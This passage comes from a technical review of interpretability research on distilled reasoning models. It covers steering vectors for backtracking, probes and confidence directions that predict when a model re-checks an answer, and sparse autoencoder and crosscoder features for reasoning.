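Ward and colleagues took vectors from windows of tokens at different distances before the backtracking sentence, to keep the word "Wait" from dominating the vector. At layer 10 of the student, the best window ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before that sentence, which usually covers the start of the previous sentence. The resulting vector produced more hesitation words than one taken from the backtracking itself, which suggests that the effect doesn't come simply from the word "Wait". Across all 32 layers, vectors from around layer 10 worked best, close to the layer 12 that Venhoff and colleagues had chosen for the same student.

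These activations cannot carry information from the upcoming "Wait", but they could carry information from an earlier one. If hesitations cluster within a trace, a position shortly before one "Wait" is more likely than average to be shortly after another. Excluding positions that closely follow a hesitation word would test for this.

### The same direction in the base model

The researchers next ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the student's traces and computed a second vector from the base model's activations. This vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the student's own, and adding it to the student's activations induced backtracking about as well. This suggests that distillation did not create the direction.

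A cosine of 0.74 is far above chance, but chance is too weak a baseline because the student began as a copy of the base model and both models processed identical text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained in one model often keep part of their effect in a closely related one, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves many such directions roughly in place. The cosine between the two models' deduction vectors would show whether 0.74 is unusual, but Ward and colleagues don't report it.

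Their most striking result was that steering with either vector did not make the base model backtrack. If steering had made both models write "Wait", the vectors would have seemed either to make that word more likely or to activate a backtracking mechanism that the base model already had.

The contrast between the two models is weaker than it looks, because they write "Wait" at different rates without the vector. Suppose a vector only adds 3 to the logit of "Wait", which multiplies its odds by 20. In a student that would have written "Wait" with probability 2%, the probability rises to 29%. In a base model that would have written it once in 100,000 tokens, the rate rises to once in 5,000, and a count over a few responses would probably find nothing. A vector that only makes the word more likely could therefore appear to work only in the student. Comparing changes in log-odds would remove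 this problem.

Counting "wait" and "hmm" would also miss a base model that re-checks its work in other words. For example, *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from a pretrained Qwen model that uses neither word but revisits an earlier step under the heading "Reconsider".

### Comparing with other disturbances

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of the five alternatives the researchers tried: the overall mean activation, random Gaussian noise, a scaled copy of each activation added to itself, and vectors for deduction and for initializing. These comparisons test whether any disturbance to the network makes a student model backtrack. If scaling up the activations had worked equally well, the direction would not have mattered. An equally strong effect from the deduction vector would have pointed to something that all the labelled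 sentences share, a real concern because the vectors for different behaviours are so similar.

Noise did make the student write "Wait" more often, though. Ward and colleagues call this effect non-trivial in the paper and small in their forum post, and report informally that the text remained coherent. One explanation is that noise causes small slips, which the student then notices in its own text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found similar self-correction in models without reasoning training. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards topics unrelated to the question, and in 7.4% of responses it broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. About half of those restarts improved the answer. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses across their models.

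When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it also corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Much of the hesitation is thus a reaction to bad text, whatever its source. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered in under 1% of its steered responses, but a student trained on hundreds of thousands of traces full of re-checks might react much more readily. The backtracking vector may therefore work partly by causing mistakes that the student then corrects. Adding the vector at a single position and reading the next-token probabilities immediately would rule this out, because the student would not yet have written anything to correct.

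### The logit lens score

The most direct test for a word booster applies the logit lens to the steering vector $v$ itself, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Ward and colleagues averaged the resulting logits over the tokens associated with backtracking:

$$s(v) = (W_U v) \cdot \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert_1}, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is a backtracking keyword} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

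The base-derived vector has no significant positive score for the keywords "wait" and "but" at layer 10, so the result doesn't support the trivial explanation that steering works by directly promoting those words. Vectors from later layers do score positively, but they steer less well. If the trivial explanation were right, they should steer better.

The score is less sensitive than it should be because, according to the paper, its keyword set covers every vocabulary token that contains "wait" or "but". Taken literally, that includes tokens such as "button" and "distribution". If 20 of 200 tokens in the set were forms of "Wait", and a vector raised those by 2 logits and left the rest unchanged, the score would be only 0.2. The score does detect the later-layer vectors, but one restricted to the forms of "Wait" would be more convincing.

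The logit lens also gives little information about the vector's indirect effects. More than 20 layers follow layer 10, and some of them must turn the vector into a higher logit for "Wait", or the student wouldn't write it. The test rules out a direct effect on the word's logit, but the vector could still represent little more than an early prediction that the student will soon hesitate.

Even this limited result conflicts with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which argues for a general account of steering in which a vector's effect depends on its projection through the unembedding. Its evidence includes tests on factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where middle-layer vectors without such a projection had no effect. If that account were right, the layer-10 backtracking vector should have had no effect either.

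### The direction as a detector

If the direction were the student's trigger for backtracking, the student's activations should move along it shortly before each backtrack and rarely at other times. Ward and colleagues tested this by subtracting the mean activation from the student's activations and projecting the result onto the base-derived vector. In an unsteered trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the projection was positive over much of the text. They found that the student sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present. These case studies don't measure how accurately the projection predicts backtracking, but they count against the simplest reading of the steering results, which is that the direction triggers backtracking.

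The researchers concluded that the direction is probably one of several heuristics that together lead to backtracking. This would also explain why steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. If the student backtracks only when the sum of several signals crosses a threshold, a small addition to one of them usually won't change whether it backtracks.

There is another explanation, which requires only one signal. Suppose the activation has two numbers,

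$$h = s\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1),$$

where $s$ is the signal that prompts backtracking and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the position in the sentence. Let $s$ and $n$ be independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If $n$ has the same average before backtracking as elsewhere, the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$. Projecting the activation onto that direction gives $s + n$, which is nearly all $n$ and has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.2$ with $s$. The direction would seem to be active almost everywhere.

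A later layer can still recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, because $(s + n) - n = s$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation raises that difference by 1, so this direction works well for steering even though it is a poor detector. The best linear detector is $\Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $v$ is the difference of means. Here it points along $(1, -1)$, which cancels $n$. The poor projections in the ant trace therefore don't show that the student lacks a clean backtracking signal. Training a separate probe at the same positions would be a fairer test.

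Haufe (2013) drew this distinction in neuroscience, warning that a classifier's weights can mislead researchers about where a brain signal comes from, since a classifier may give weight to a channel only to cancel noise. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the argument to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Because the encoder detects features and the decoder reconstructs the activation from them, Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder's directions as the features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that in Gemma-2 models, the features that respond to a word are rarely the ones that make the model produce it.

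The size of the gap depends on the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the angle between the best detecting direction and the best controlling direction is near 0° for output format but about 83° for hallucination. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values that a response emphasises have cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the matching contrast directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, one check that those contrasts control the emphasis used written personas instead of changes to the activations. The bias direction that Liu and Sreedhar tested in R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the opposite problem from the backtracking vector, since a probe could detect the bias but steering barely changed it.

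### Steering beyond the natural range

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured how far effective steering departs from a model's natural activations. It took vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and compared their lengths with the natural change in activation between a prompt whose examples demonstrate the task and one with the examples scrambled. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Scaled to the natural length, the vectors produced less than 2% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer.

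A separate experiment by Shih and colleagues gives an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the models' internal record of that state without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other. When the researchers swapped the next move, the result changed to match. Later computation therefore used the edited value, whereas a steering vector might only have forced an answer.

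Nobody has an equally exact prediction for backtracking, but the question of size applies here too. The formula in the paper by Ward and colleagues doesn't rescale the vector. If they steered with the vector as defined, a strength of 1 adds the average difference that occurs naturally, and the strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in the table above add 4, 8 and 12 times that difference. A better test of whether ordinary backtracking depends on this direction would be to remove it from an unsteered student and count the backtracks that remain.

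### An old representation with a new use

Together, these results support the claim that the student repurposes a representation the base model already had. The base model's activations differ, on average, between positions that precede the student's backtracking and other positions. Shifting the student's activations in the direction of that difference makes it write hesitation words, but the same change has no visible effect in the base model. Since the vector does not directly make "Wait" more likely, later layers of the student must respond to it in a way that the base model's layers don't.

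An early workshop listing gives the paper's title as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*. Changing "mechanisms" to "representations" was a good decision, because a mechanism for backtracking would include the step from the representation to the behaviour, and the experiments showed no sign of that step in the base model.

A base model has to represent many properties of text in order to predict it, presumably including whether someone has just proposed an answer. Fine-tuning can attach a new response to one of those properties more easily than it can build a new detector, so repurposing in this sense is not very surprising. Ward and colleagues describe the result as an "existence proof", which leaves open how much of backtracking works this way. The extent matters for the wider dispute over whether distillation teaches new mechanisms or mostly redeploys old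 ones, as *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues.

What the direction represents is still unknown. The researchers investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. Confidence is plausible because Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that a direction computed from a model's stated confidence can change how likely the model is to backtrack. They found this in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two other models.

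### Evidence from other experiments

Ward and colleagues examined a single student. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same student and base model with a different method, learning one set of features for both models at layer 15. They identified the features that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before it appeared. Many of these were shared by both models, which fits the idea of reuse. But strengthening some of the features that raised the probability produced only strings like "WaitWait", so this student does have features that only boost the word, five layers above the direction Ward and colleagues studied.

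Zhu and colleagues come closest to a replication on other students. In both R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at similar tokens, such as full stops, that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The two groups separated visibly in both models. The difference vector was unlike the embedding of "wait", which is consistent with the logit lens result. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B is related to this student's base model but is not the same model. Zhu and colleagues also did not report steering the student with a vector from the pretrained model, which was the central test in the Llama experiments.

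Zhu and colleagues' results differ from those of Ward and colleagues on whether steering affects a pretrained model. Strengthening the reflection direction in Qwen2.5-7B raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and doubled the length of its responses. Their method amplifies whatever is already present along the direction, often at several layers, whereas Ward and colleagues added a fixed vector at one layer. The studies also measured different outcomes, and accuracy and length can both increase without the model re-checking anything. Zhu and colleagues did find that Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 18.6% of cases when it continued the student's reasoning from just before a "wait", compared with 0.6% when it wrote its own solutions. Steering a base model partway through a student's trace might therefore produce backtracking that steering it from the start of a response does not.

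## Testing whether internal confidence decides when a student backtracks

Internal confidence can decide when a student backtracks only if the student's activations carry some information about whether its current answer is right. Probes show that they do, but it is harder to show that the student uses this information. In the most direct test on an R1 student, Cheng and colleagues found a confidence direction that strongly changes backtracking when added to the activations but doesn't track when the student stops on its own.

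### Probes for answer correctness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five R1 students and on QwQ-32B. They cut each trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted the answer that each chunk reached and marked it right or wrong. The probe takes the last layer's hidden state $e$ at the chunk's final token and outputs the probability that the answer is correct:

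$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big).$$

The team also tried linear probes. For each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, they picked the smallest of the ten best probes. The pick was a linear probe in 15 of them, so the information is fairly easy to read.

The table gives results for the MATH problems. The third column shows how often the students' intermediate answers were correct in the training data, which is roughly what a probe would score by always answering "correct". Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct.

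| Student | Probe accuracy (%) | Answers that are correct (%) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5B | 84 | 68 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-7B | 87 | 80 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-32B | 89 | 84 | 0.06 |
| Llama-8B | 80 | 77 | 0.03 |
| Llama-70B | 89 | 83 | 0.07 |

The accuracies are less impressive when compared with the third column. For Llama-8B, the probe is only about three points more accurate than always answering "correct". A better measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On MATH, Llama-8B's probe reaches 0.84. The probes are well calibrated on MATH and GSM8K, but on AIME their calibration error rises to between 0.09 and 0.14 for the five students.

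How well a probe transfers depends on how similar the datasets are. A Llama-8B probe trained on GSM8K scores 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH itself, and a MATH probe transfers just as well to GSM8K. On AIME, probes trained on these two easier datasets still rank answers reasonably well (0.69 and 0.76), but their probabilities are off by 25 to 28 points on average. On multiple-choice logic questions, the GSM8K probe falls to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues report similar tables for the other models, but these seem to repeat Llama-8B's scores as the baseline, so their gains and losses aren't reliable.

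The probe can also save tokens. Zhang and colleagues stopped Llama-8B's reasoning at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the student used 24% fewer tokens and reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers worked less well, with about 82.5% accuracy compared with the probe's 87.4% for the same token use.

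Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to use information they encode. The result is some evidence against the idea that confidence controls backtracking. If the student already stopped whenever this signal was high, using the probe to stop it early would save few tokens.

### What the probes may be reading

A correctness probe could score well just by detecting how hard the problem is. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Its linear probe, applied to the last token of a complete trace, reached an AUROC of 0.852 on the 7B student. But that student had both right and wrong attempts on only 14 problems, and on those the wrong attempts got, if anything, slightly lower error scores than the right ones. The sample is too small to settle the matter, so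 difficulty could still explain the probe's AUROC on this student.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to fix errors, by steering, patching and prompting for a retry, and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal". They tested this only on Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training, and they measured whether accuracy improved, not whether the signal affects backtracking. A model could re-check because of low confidence and still fail to find the mistake.

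A probe may also be picking up information that is available in the visible text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states.

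They then looked for the point at which each wrong trace went wrong. They sampled 4 to 16 continuations from many positions in the trace and marked the step after which the model almost never recovered. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the traces with such a step as probably correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable throughout. At 4B, a probe trained specifically to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. Always guessing the same fraction of the way through the trace came that close 46.9% of the time, and the probe didn't beat this baseline in any of ten runs.

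This counts against a simple confidence account, because useful backtracking needs a signal that changes when the reasoning goes wrong. A signal that reflects only the difficulty of the problem can't determine the step at which a student should backtrack. The labels are noisy, though. Of 815 traces in which one round of sampling had found a fatal step, another round assigned 84 to a different type of failure. At 8B, the correctness probe's score did fall at the fatal step compared with other steps at similar positions, so the hidden states seem to contain at least some local information.

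### Answer proposals

Cheng and colleagues narrowed the question to moments when the student could either stop or continue. They call these moments answer proposals, meaning sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly finish within a couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 24" counts, while "Let me make sure 24 is correct" and "Maybe it's 24" don't. They used a language model to identify the proposals, with a precision of about 0.89 against their own labels, and checked the last proposal in each trace by hand.

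The data were 3,025 finished traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). In 87.6% of these traces, the student proposed only one distinct answer. Across all traces, it made an average of 5.7 proposals per trace.

Two consecutive sentences that restate the answer count as two proposals, so the count of nearly five per trace is not a count of re-checks. A hesitation word ("Wait", "But", "Hmm" and a few others) followed 61.8% of the student's proposals before the last one, or about 2.9 per trace, and 1.9% of final proposals. The next word is therefore a good sign of whether the student is about to stop, although the student also continued after the 38% of earlier proposals that had no hesitation word after them.

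Other students show the same redundancy. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models, including the 7B and Llama-8B students, and found that over 90% of re-checks left the answer unchanged. Re-checks took between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt prompted the re-checks. The same pattern appears in the data from Cheng and colleagues, where the 32B student's traces with a single distinct answer averaged 6.2 proposals on grade-school problems and 4.7 on AIME.

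Students may re-check their answers as much as they do largely out of a habit copied from the teacher. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two Instruct models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces wrote 5,636 more tokens of re-checking per response than those trained on the shortest. Their accuracy was about 4 points higher, nearly all of it from better first answers. The team also varied the share of training traces in which a re-check had corrected a mistake, from none to all. The resulting models turned a wrong answer into a right one about 4% to 6% of the time, regardless of that share.

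The hypothesis worth testing is that training sets how often a student re-checks its work overall, while confidence determines where it does so.

### A direction from the student's self-rating

At the end of each proposal, Cheng and colleagues appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities of the ten digits. The self-rating is their expected value,

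$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p(d).$$

Such ratings are a reasonable place to start. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence matches accuracy better in reasoning models than in other models, and that the match improves as the trace progresses.

The researchers split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each side, and subtracted the mean activation of the low-rated group from that of the high-rated group to get a direction. They recorded the activations at the last token of the appended sentence, when the student is about to rate itself rather than write "Wait". Directions from the five benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85, and asking for a rating out of 100 or a choice of "low", "medium" or "high" gave similar results.

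They then added or subtracted the direction at the last token of a proposal without the rating prompt and measured the total probability that a hesitation word came next. For comparison, they built a commitment direction, the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. The table shows the student's results on 500 test proposals, half of them final. Each gap is the distance between the average effects of adding and subtracting the direction.

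| Direction | Groups it separates | Gap in probability of hesitating | Gap in self-rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | High and low self-ratings | 0.744 | 6.089 |
| Confidence, position-matched | The same, at similar points in the trace | 0.695 | 6.134 |
| Commitment | Final and earlier proposals | 0.814 | 0.563 |
| Next word | Low and high probability of hesitating | 0.945 | 1.079 |

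The confidence direction changes the chance of hesitating nearly as much as the commitment direction does, even though it was built without using information about hesitation. Self-ratings rise through a trace, so a high rating might only reflect a late position. Matching the high- and low-confidence groups by position removed 92% of the difference in position but kept 93% of the effect.

These interventions are large. The student's gap of 0.744 comes from full strength, where the added vector is as long as a typical activation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the direction this way without intervention.

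Steering the student toward confidence also often suppresses the "Wait" without ending its reasoning. The researchers took earlier proposals that the student had followed with a hesitation word, and added the confidence direction at full strength to the last token only. The probability of a hesitation word fell from 83% to about 12%, but the share of traces that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens rose only from 11% to 37%. Appending a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" had a smaller effect on the next word but ended 56% of the traces.

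### Why the reverse transfer fails

The commitment direction barely changes the self-rating, with a gap of 0.563 points compared with 6.089 for the confidence direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular. Near the best layer for confidence steering, their cosine similarity averages 0.028 across the three models Cheng and colleagues tested and never exceeds 0.122.

The logit lens suggests why. Subtracting the student's commitment direction promotes words like "But" and "However" in English and Chinese, so a large part of this direction concerns the next word. The confidence direction decodes to words such as "uncertain" at one end and "flawless" at the other. Perhaps later layers turn confidence into both a rating and a choice of next word, while the commitment direction changes only the choice of word and not the underlying judgement.

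If confidence comes before commitment, the confidence direction should work best in earlier layers than the commitment direction. This holds in Olmo 3 32B, an openly released reasoning model, where the confidence direction works best at layer 23 and the commitment direction at layer 43. In the student, both work best at layer 46, so this result doesn't support that order.

The test may also understate the commitment direction's effect on self-ratings. The researchers steered at the end of the rating prompt, where the student is choosing a digit, but the commitment direction comes from the end of a proposal. It would be fairer to add it at the proposal and then ask for a rating. However, the confidence direction still had an effect after the opposite move, from the rating prompt to the proposal, so the asymmetry probably isn't just an artefact of position.

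### Effects on length and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues next kept the steering on while the model continued from a proposal. Averaged over three models, adding confidence after a non-final proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18. Subtracting confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. In the student, adding confidence removed 1,446 tokens and 4.36 proposals without changing accuracy, while subtracting it added 1,877 tokens and 3.31 proposals and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

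The losses come from the student abandoning correct answers. On problems it sometimes got wrong, the unsteered student abandoned a correct proposal for a wrong final answer in 9% of continuations. Steering its confidence down raised this to 13%, and steering it up lowered it to 6%. Lower confidence also made the student re-check more, but it recovered from wrong proposals only slightly more often, in 19% of cases instead of 17%.

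In a final test, the researchers steered every token from the start, at a tenth of full strength. The table compares the student with Olmo 3 32B and Qwen 3 32B, both trained with reinforcement learning.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traces with one distinct answer (%) | 87.6 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Proposals per trace | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Hesitation gap, confidence direction | 0.744 | 0.645 | 0.585 |
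| Hesitation gap, commitment direction | 0.814 | 0.641 | 0.556 |
| Change in remaining tokens, confidence added after a non-final proposal | −1,446 | −618 | −1,906 |
| Change in length, steering from the start (%) | −20.0 | −8.4 | −15.2 |
| Change in accuracy, steering from the start (points) | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Correlation of confidence projection with stopping | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The student is the easiest of the three to steer by the hesitation measure, and it saves the largest share of tokens. Its average loss of 1.2 points is within the margin of error, but it has a clear loss on OMEGA-500 of between 2.1 and 7.8 points. Steering only after the student had written 5,000 tokens reduced the average loss to 0.7 points but halved the token savings.

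### Confidence in unsteered traces

The self-rating is only a little higher at proposals where the model stops than at other proposals, but it should be clearly higher if confidence decides when a model backtracks. Across all three models, the rank correlation between the self-rating and stopping is 0.15 when all proposals are pooled and 0.22 when each proposal is compared with others in the same trace. The student's correlations are 0.17 and 0.25. These are somewhat less weak than they look, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome, which limits the student's correlations to about 0.66 and 0.63. But ratings rise through a trace and the model always stops at the last proposal, so some of the correlation within traces may only reflect position.

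A weak correlation doesn't refute a causal effect. Suppose the logit of hesitating is $-c - m$, where $c$ is confidence and $m$ is everything else that favours stopping, such as the length of the trace so far or a habit learned from the teacher. Let the two be independent, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. The correlation between confidence and the logit is then

$$-\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1^2}} \approx -0.20,$$

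and confidence accounts for about 4% of the variation. Yet a researcher who raises $c$ by 3, which is fifteen standard deviations, cuts an 80% chance of hesitating to 17%. Confidence has a real effect at every proposal in this example, and it hardly ever decides the outcome. The example also reproduces the failed reverse transfer. Final and earlier proposals differ mostly in $m$, so a direction fitted to that difference mostly changes $m$, which has no effect on the self-rating.

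So confidence may still influence backtracking, but the correlations are strong evidence that it doesn't usually decide when a student backtracks. The correlations are weakest in traces that end in a wrong answer, where doubt would be most useful. The student's pooled correlation in those traces is 0.00. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes end with a remark about how long they have spent, and commit to an answer without sounding confident.

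The self-rating is only a rough measure of internal confidence. The projection of the activations onto the confidence direction does better in Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, where it correlates with stopping at 0.64 and 0.49, but in the student that correlation is zero. The student's projection does correlate with the probability of a hesitation word, at −0.46, and that relationship must come mostly from differences within the earlier proposals or within the final ones. The projection seems to help predict whether the next word will be "Wait", but not whether the student is finished. As with the backtracking vector, a direction can steer well and still be a poor detector, so a probe trained on the student's proposals might give a better signal.

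Confidence seems to drive at least one similar decision in other language models, which is whether to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models declined less often when confidence signals were boosted and more often when they were suppressed. Stated confidence also predicted when the models would decline without steering. For the R1 student, the evidence that confidence predicts backtracking without steering is weak.

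The difference between the student and the other two models could arise because reinforcement learning ties confidence to stopping, while imitation teaches only the appearance of that link. Three models can't establish this, particularly since the student's direction came from GSM8K and the other two from AIME. A cleaner comparison would be between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and MiroMind-M1-RL-32B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that the extra training improved its first answers by 4.6 points and the contribution of its re-checks by only 0.3. Measuring the confidence projection in MiroMind-M1-RL-32B would show whether the link to stopping appears when the same student starts learning from its own attempts.

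## Finding reasoning features and checking that they are not merely word detectors

Steering vectors and probes start from something the researcher has decided to look for, such as backtracking or confidence. Sparse autoencoders instead learn tens of thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and the researcher then searches those directions for ones related to reasoning. Several groups have found candidates in the R1 students, and adding some of them to the activations clearly changes how a student writes. But researchers mostly chose and labelled these candidates by the words they are active around. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested candidates from six models, including one student, and found none that tracked reasoning independently of its usual wording.

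### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy activations through a bottleneck. It takes the activation $x$ at one token, computes a list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the original from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the copy $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training minimises

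$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity so that the network learns to reconstruct each activation from few features. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It has 65,536 features, while each activation has 4,096 numbers. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from chat logs and similar text and half from R1's traces. On average, 85 features are active at a token, and together they account for 84.2% of the variance in the activations. The other 15.8% could contain information about reasoning that no feature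 captures.

Some groups drop the penalty and use a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps the $K$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes in the activations that remain nonzero.

A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. The base model and the student read the same text, and one set of features has to reconstruct both of their activations:

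$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i} W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{(i)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, \qquad i \in \{\text{base}, \text{student}\}.$$

Each feature $k$ therefore has a single activation but two directions, one per model, and the loss adds up both reconstruction errors and both lengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert a^{(i)} - \hat{a}^{(i)} \rVert^2 + \sum_k f_k \sum_i \lVert d_k^{(i)} \rVert .$$

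If a feature helps to reconstruct only the student, a long base direction adds to the penalty without improving the copy, so training shrinks it. The share

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{student}} \rVert}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_k^{\text{student}} \rVert}$$

is then about 0.5 for a feature that both models use and close to 1 for one that only the student uses. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this sorting is imperfect.

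### How a feature gets the label "reasoning"

With tens of thousands of features, nobody can read through them all, so researchers rank them. One method compares two collections of text. Ma and colleagues ran models on reasoning traces and on ordinary web text, took each feature's highest activation in every 64-token passage, and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

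$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Another method starts from a list of reasoning words and looks for features that are active near them. A third estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the probability of a particular next word, usually "Wait".

The second and third methods explicitly select features by words. The first does so indirectly, because traces differ from web text in vocabulary as much as in anything else. Labelling can have the same bias. Hu and colleagues labelled their transcoder adapter features using a rubric that classifies "hmm" and "wait" as reasoning but "therefore" as language.

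Words are poor indicators of reasoning steps partly because one word can have several uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorted each "wait" in a trace by whether it came before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, "wait" usually extended or reconsidered the reasoning, and afterward it mostly introduced a check of a finished solution. It can also introduce a continuation, as in "Wait, that's interesting. So ...". Unlike a feature that only detects the word, a backtracking feature ought to respond differently to these cases.

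### Steering Qwen students towards over-thinking

The earliest of these studies was *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025). For each of three Qwen students (1.5B, 7B and 14B), Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer of the student and its base model, using 200 million tokens of R1 traces and 200 million of general text. The student and base shared most features. The 14B crosscoder's features were the most skewed towards the student, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own.

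GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features most specific to the student and the 100 most specific to the base model. The student's features included one for self-reflection, often active near "Wait", and one for verifying a computation. Some of the base model's features also responded to reasoning text, but Baek and Tegmark think those only detect the word, because they could not steer the base model into correcting itself.

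To test whether the features affect the models' output, the researchers chose four kinds of word: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. For each kind, they switched off features that were often active on those words and had $r_k$ above 0.5. The logits of the target words fell sharply in the students but hardly changed in the base models.

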